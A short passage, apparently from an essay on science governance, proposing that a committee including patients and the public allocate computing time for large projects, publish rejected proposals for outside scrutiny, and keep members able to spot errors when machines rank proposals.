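For large projects, a committee would also have to decide who gets the computing time. It could include patients and other members of the public alongside scientists, in the spirit of Kitcher's discussion. It could also publish the proposals it turned down, so that outside specialists could object if it had missed a good one. Many applicants would use machines to write their proposals, and the committee would be tempted to use one to rank them. The committee would need at least a few members who could tell when the ranking was wrong.
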